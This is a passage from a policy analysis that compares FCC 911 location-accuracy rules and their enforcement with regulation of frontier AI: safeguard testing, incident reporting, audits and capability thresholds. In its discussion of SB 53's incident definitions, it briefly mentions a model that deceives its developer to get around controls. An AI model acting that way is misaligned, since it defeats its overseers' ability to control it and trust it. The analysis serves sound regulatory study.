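The first two rows resemble the 2019 dispute, in which some companies were already working with a limit that others called premature. The biological row is closer to the situation with height accuracy in 2015, when the FCC had no defensible number and required testing, a proposal and a date for the decision. That approach would suit safeguards too. A regulator could require developers to submit their classifiers to a shared set of attacks by a fixed date, then choose the required blocking rate after seeing the results.

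Anthropic's reason for not adopting its stricter recommendations on its own is that competitors would move ahead. This is a claim about cost and competition, not technical feasibility, so it supports a common rule. The carriers faced less of this problem because the FCC's limits also bound their competitors. A national AI rule would only partly solve it, since developers abroad might not be covered.

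Delay is also riskier for an AI regulator than it was for the FCC. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR measured in November 2026, they would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year delay. Even at half that pace, they would grow tenfold. A regulator therefore has less time to wait for better evidence, and a rule it can revise quickly is safer than a long postponement.

Mobile phones were already widely used when the FCC wrote its rules, so the agency could not bar carriers from serving the public until their location technology improved. But an unreleased AI model can be held back, and if its developer says that adequate safeguards are impossible, that is a reason to do so rather than lower the safeguard requirement. The same applies to a diagnostic tool that cannot reach its reliability threshold, unless its patients would otherwise get no diagnosis. In that case,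 a limited release with doctors checking the results may do less harm than withholding the tool.

Waivers for dangerous capabilities therefore need a different form. A carrier with a waiver still located callers, but less accurately, while a developer excused from its safeguards would give more people access to a dangerous model. An AI waiver could let a developer use a different safeguard if an outside tester found it equally strong, or release the model only to vetted customers until the required safeguard was ready. The developer would have to name the model, list the alternatives it had tried and give a date for full compliance, as the FCC required of carriers in 2000.

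## Checking results in use, enforcing and revising

Once a requirement takes effect, the regulator must check whether products meet it outside the test, act when they don't, and revise the rule if it measures the wrong thing. For 911 location, the FCC relies mainly on carriers' own signed statements, backed by test results and records of real calls.

### From a test pass to a presumption

The current rules appear in the eCFR's *911 Service*, the US government's online text of the regulation. A carrier goes through five steps:

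1. Its location technology passes in the test bed.
2. Within 60 days after each deadline, the carrier certifies that it complies and that it has deployed the technology in the way the testers tested it.
3. It reports which methods located its real 911 calls in the six test cities. National carriers report every quarter and smaller ones every six months. A small carrier with no service in those cities uses data from the largest county it serves.
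4. The FCC presumes that the carrier complies.
5. If the carrier adds a new technology, or changes its network so that the old test results no longer fit, it has to certify again.

The certificate also lets the FCC treat results from the six cities as typical of the carrier's whole network. Carriers don't have to attach any evidence to it. In a May 2026 order, the FCC said the indoor rules "rely on carrier compliance certifications without requiring submission of testing data".

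The certificate doesn't show how many callers' phones report a height, because a carrier meets its deployment duty for height once it has offered the technology to customers whose phones can use it, even if they decline it or later turn it off. That is fair to carriers, who can't force anyone to install software.

### How a call centre can object

In 2014 the carriers argued that passing the test bed should be enough to show compliance. CTIA said the arrangement would become useless if the FCC accepted complaints about particular places, and AT&T called local enforcement an "administrative nightmare". The state 911 administrators, however, worried that a pass in the test bed would stop them from acting against a carrier that performed badly in their area.

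The FCC sided with the administrators. It kept enforcement at the level of the county or call centre, and said that live call data "or other objective measurements" could rebut the presumption. But a call centre has to meet several conditions before it can ask the FCC to enforce the rules:

- The complaint must concern its own area.
- It must have policies for collecting all the location information that carriers offer. In practice this often means "rebidding", or asking the network for an updated position after the first one arrives.
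- It must give the carrier 30 days' written notice, including all the documents it intends to rely on.
- It must give the carrier a chance to solve the problem informally. It can go to the FCC if it is still dissatisfied after 90 days.

APCO thought the rebidding condition was vague and would become irrelevant as technology improved. The condition is still reasonable, because the first position may come only from the antenna, and a centre that never requested the location again would be blaming the carrier for its own failure to do so.

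Carriers must keep records of every 911 call for two years and give them to any call centre that asks. The records include the method used to locate the call and the carrier's estimate of the location's uncertainty. A centre can use them to show that a carrier often fell back on antenna locations, but not that its height estimates were wrong, because the records don't include the caller's true position.

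### What the call records leave out

The FCC's 2020 order describes the height-accuracy limit as 3 metres for 80 percent of calls "as demonstrated in the test bed", so the proof of accuracy comes from test calls. Records of real calls show only how often carriers used each technology. The FCC conceded in 2025 that these records contain no information about how well height technologies perform in service.

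The records have also become less informative. Carriers located 17 percent of 911 calls with device-based hybrid methods in 2017 and 80 percent by 2022. In these methods, the phone combines satellite signals, Wi-Fi and its own sensors. The reports put Google's and Apple's hybrid systems under the same label. A carrier's score now depends mostly on how that one category performed in the test bed, and the detailed results are confidential.

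The carriers certified their height technology using tests run from December 2021 to May 2022. They followed the ATIS method, which weights the result for each type of area by its share of real calls. Most calls came from suburbs, so poor results in city centres counted for little. The invented figures below show how a product can pass overall and fail where callers are most likely to be in tall buildings.

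| Type of area | Share of real calls | Test calls within 3 metres | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense urban | 5% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Urban | 20% | 70% | 14.0 |
| Suburban | 60% | 85% | 51.0 |
| Rural | 15% | 90% | 13.5 |
| All areas | 100% | | 81.5% |

ATIS had recommended weighting by indoor calls, but the records don't separate indoor calls from outdoor ones. CTIA also reported that the Google and Apple systems "together" met the limit. If 60 percent of a carrier's customers used a system that succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the rest used one that succeeded 66 percent of the time, the combined success rate would be just over 80 percent. The FCC accepted that its rules might allow this kind of averaging.

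A call centre could check heights itself at little cost. Suppose its staff made one test call from a known floor in each of 30 buildings, and only 18 of the reported heights were within 3 metres. A product that was within 3 metres 80 percent of the time would get 18 or fewer right in only about one such trial in 100. The carrier could still reply that the limit applies to the test bed, and the FCC has not said how it would rule. Fire crews could also record the floor where they found each caller, because live call data don't include it.

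### The settlements of 2021 and 2024

In February 2021 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each asked for an 18-month extension of the April height deadline, partly because the pandemic had interrupted testing. After the deadline passed, the FCC's enforcement staff investigated all three, and on 3 June the FCC announced settlements. Each carrier had to start sending height data, where available, nationwide within seven days, adopt a compliance plan with testing and regular reports, and pay $100,000, according to TLP's *T-Mobile, Verizon, and AT&T enter into Consent Decrees* (2021).

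The International Association of Fire Chiefs (2021), which had opposed the extension, told its members that the settlements denied it. That is only partly true, because the carriers got until 3 April 2022 to meet the accuracy limit, which was 12 of the 18 extra months they had requested. Fierce Network's *Commissioners say FCC let carriers off the hook for 911 vertical* reported criticism from FCC commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington.

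The payments were small. The FCC had once estimated that a height requirement would cost at most $36 million a year for all phones, so the combined $300,000 equaled about three days of that cost. In 2007 it had proposed fining Sprint Nextel alone more than four times that total. But the FCC got heights for the whole country almost four years before its nationwide deadline. Callers outside the 25 largest markets gained most, although nobody had yet shown that the heights were accurate. In 2020 the FCC had refused the carriers' offer of wider coverage in place of the first deadline.

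The three carriers certified on 2 June 2022 that they had met the limit as of 3 April. In the next settlement, in November 2024, DISH Wireless admitted that it had launched 5G voice service in two of the largest markets in January 2023 without any height technology, and had then kept launching in others. It certified compliance in April 2024 and paid $100,000, the same amount as carriers many times its size.

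All four settlements were about late deployment, which is easy to prove, and none was about wrong heights from a carrier. The FCC's 2025 account of the rules mentions no call centre that had overcome the presumption.

### What the FCC proposed in 2025

The clearest shortfall was in dispatchable locations. The national carriers reported 310,542 calls with a dispatchable location in 2023 and part of 2024, equal to 0.89 percent of the number of calls with a height. Both figures come from live call data, which work well here because the FCC only has to count the calls. The agency could not give a similar figure for inaccurate heights, so it relied on complaints that the heights were often imprecise and hard to use.

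The proposal would change most links in the compliance chain.

| Subject | Current practice | 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the test bed | Carriers may average across types of area | A product must meet the 3-metre limit in each type |
| Products that passed earlier | Still count | National carriers have 24 months, and smaller ones 36, to deploy products that pass under the new method |
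| Access to test data | Smaller carriers pay a fee and have no guaranteed date; public safety groups sign strict secrecy agreements | Both get full data free within 30 days, still in confidence |
| Objecting to a test pass | No procedure | APCO, NENA and the state administrators can object until 60 days after a carrier certifies |
| Records of dispatchable locations | Show that a call had one | Also show which technology supplied it, and in which type of area |
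| Height | Above the ellipsoid | Above the ellipsoid and above ground, within 12 months for national carriers and 24 for smaller ones |

The FCC also asked whether it should presume that test reports are public, and whether carriers should run a shared website for complaints from call centres.

Converting a phone's height to height above ground takes one subtraction. If a phone is 1,612 metres above the ellipsoid and the ground there is at 1,594 metres, the caller is 18 metres up, or about five storeys. The US Geological Survey offers free terrain maps with a point roughly every 10 metres. The FCC thought it would be cheaper for carriers to do the conversion once than for thousands of call centres to do it separately.

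Height above ground depends on the ground height at the caller's location, so a horizontal error can cause a vertical one. On a street that rises 6 metres in every 100, a horizontal error of 50 metres along the slope changes the ground height by 3 metres, the entire vertical allowance. In a steep city, a height that met the limit when measured above the ellipsoid could therefore miss it when converted to height above ground. The FCC asked how large such errors would be and whether it could tighten the 50-metre horizontal limit. NENA had warned that the existing limit could put a caller "on the right floor but in a building across the street".

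Before the vote, CTIA asked for changes to the draft, but the FCC did not make most of them, according to Communications Daily's *Public Safety FNPRMs Saw Changes of Note Before Commissioner Approval* (2025). The final version did add questions about whether call centres found the heights useful. The answers would have helped the FCC more in 2019, before it chose the format.

Public safety groups responded differently. In 2024, APCO had asked for more reliable tests, more uniform carrier reports and firmer duties to supply addresses. The FCC proposed much of what APCO wanted on tests and reports but only asked questions about addresses. In its June 2025 comments, APCO again asked for the most usable location information possible. NENA's position had changed. The FCC argued that converting to height above ground was easy, relying partly on a 2020 letter in which NENA said the agency "could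 reasonably require" carriers to pay for simple conversion. In 2025, NENA's technology chief disagreed that it was easy.

In August 2026, more than 16 months after the vote, the regulation still required only heights above the ellipsoid and included none of the proposed testing changes. A smaller carrier that reached its nationwide deadline that April could still certify under the old method.

### When a changed AI model needs a new test

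New tools or instructions can change what an AI model does without new training. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. But the law leaves each large developer to explain, in its own safety framework, how it decides whether a change is substantial.

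The timing of new tests can be set as a number. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing and at least every three months. If effective computing grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example, it takes seven or eight months to grow fourfold. The three-month limit would therefore usually apply first, and it would also catch gains from better tools, which don't show up in the training total.

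Reliability rules can treat some changes more lightly. The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes to medical software along with the software itself. The maker can then update the software within agreed limits if it passes agreed tests. Similarly, the EU's rules for high-risk AI don't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one. This approach works poorly for capability thresholds because developers can't list in advance the abilities that further training will produce.

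### Incident reports

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority. New York's RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The 911 location rules impose no such duty, so a carrier doesn't have to tell the FCC if it reports a height that is ten floors off and the crew arrives too late.

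The shorter deadline is better for an incident that is still unfolding, such as the theft of a model, but the first report will contain less information. The two laws would work best together if developers sent a brief notice within 72 hours and an explanation later.

The definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Most of SB 53's incident categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe to have already happened. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer that catches a user close to building a weapon may therefore not have to report it.

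A regulator learns very little about rare disasters without data on near misses. Suppose it would accept one catastrophe in 100 years from a model. A model ten times as dangerous would still have a 90 percent chance of getting through its first year without one. A regulator also cannot calculate a failure rate from incident reports, because they don't show whether three failures happened in a thousand uses or a billion.

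The penalties are modest for companies of this size. The RAISE Act's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 18 hours' revenue for the smallest of them. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

### Audits by outsiders

Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Under the 911 rules, by contrast, carriers certify for themselves that they have deployed a product as tested, and nobody independent routinely checks. An auditor with access to a developer's systems could confirm that the released model is the one the company tested and that its safeguards are switched on.

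Yearly audits are infrequent at the current pace of AI progress. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the models in use at the second audit could handle tasks about ten times as long as the models at the first could. One remedy, based on the FCC's rule for new certificates, is to require an extra, narrower audit after any change large enough to make the last findings out of date. The auditor, not the developer, should decide whether a change is that large.

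### Who may raise or lower a threshold

Only the FCC can change a 911 limit. It must first publish a proposal and take comments, and a court can suspend the result. This process has protected the 3-metre limit from several attempts to weaken it, but it has also prevented a tighter one. The FCC asked in 2019 about moving to 2 metres and has not done so.

AI companies can change their own capability thresholds at any time without anyone's permission. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but this duty covers only the framework that the law requires. OpenAI keeps a separate document for legal compliance, so a change to its High and Critical levels might not trigger the duty.

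The compute thresholds are harder to change. California's figure is in the statute, so the legislature has to change it, though a state department must recommend updates every year from 2027. In the EU, the European Commission can change the figure, and its change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. This is the closest match to the FCC's power over distances and probably the better model for a figure that goes out of date quickly. However, the Commission's power applies to the amount of computing, not to what a model can do.

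A regulator of dangerous capabilities should be able to tighten thresholds faster than it loosens them. It could impose a stricter threshold at once and take comments afterwards, because a mistake would mean a few months of unnecessary safeguards. It should have to publish its evidence and wait before loosening one.

### What the AI laws lack

The table compares the 911 chain with the nearest duties for developers of advanced general-purpose models.

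| Link in the 911 chain | Nearest AI duty | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A shared test for every product | The European Commission can evaluate a model itself | A test that every covered model must take |
| A certificate that the product is deployed as tested | SB 53's report on new and substantially modified models | A signed statement that the released system matches the tested one |
| Regular data from real use | SB 53's regular summaries of risk from a developer's internal use of its models | Data on public use, in a form that allows comparison |
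| A presumption that outsiders can rebut | Californians can report incidents to the state | A right to see records and demand a ruling |
| A numeric limit set by a public body | The EU and Californian compute figures | A limit on ability or reliability |

The EU's delayed rules for high-risk AI come closer to the 911 rules on reliability. Providers will have to declare that a system conforms, monitor it in use, report serious incidents and reassess it after a substantial modification. But each provider will state its own level of accuracy and, for most uses, assess its own system.

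Data from real use could measure reliability better for AI than for 911 location systems, because someone can often check the AI's answer. Suppose a clinic's software must be right 95 percent of the time, and each month a specialist checks 100 of its results chosen at random. The clinic investigates if the specialist finds ten or more errors. If the software just meets the requirement, the clinic would investigate needlessly in about 3 percent of months. If accuracy fell to 85 percent, the clinic would have about a 94 percent chance of noticing within the first month.

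Dangerous capabilities are harder to check this way. A developer can count the requests its safeguards blocked, and reviewers can check a sample of the rest for harmful ones they missed. But if only one request in a million is seriously harmful, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of including any. Testers would have to send their own harmful requests to the live service and count how many got through. For a model that anyone can download, the developer has no service to test and no records to share.
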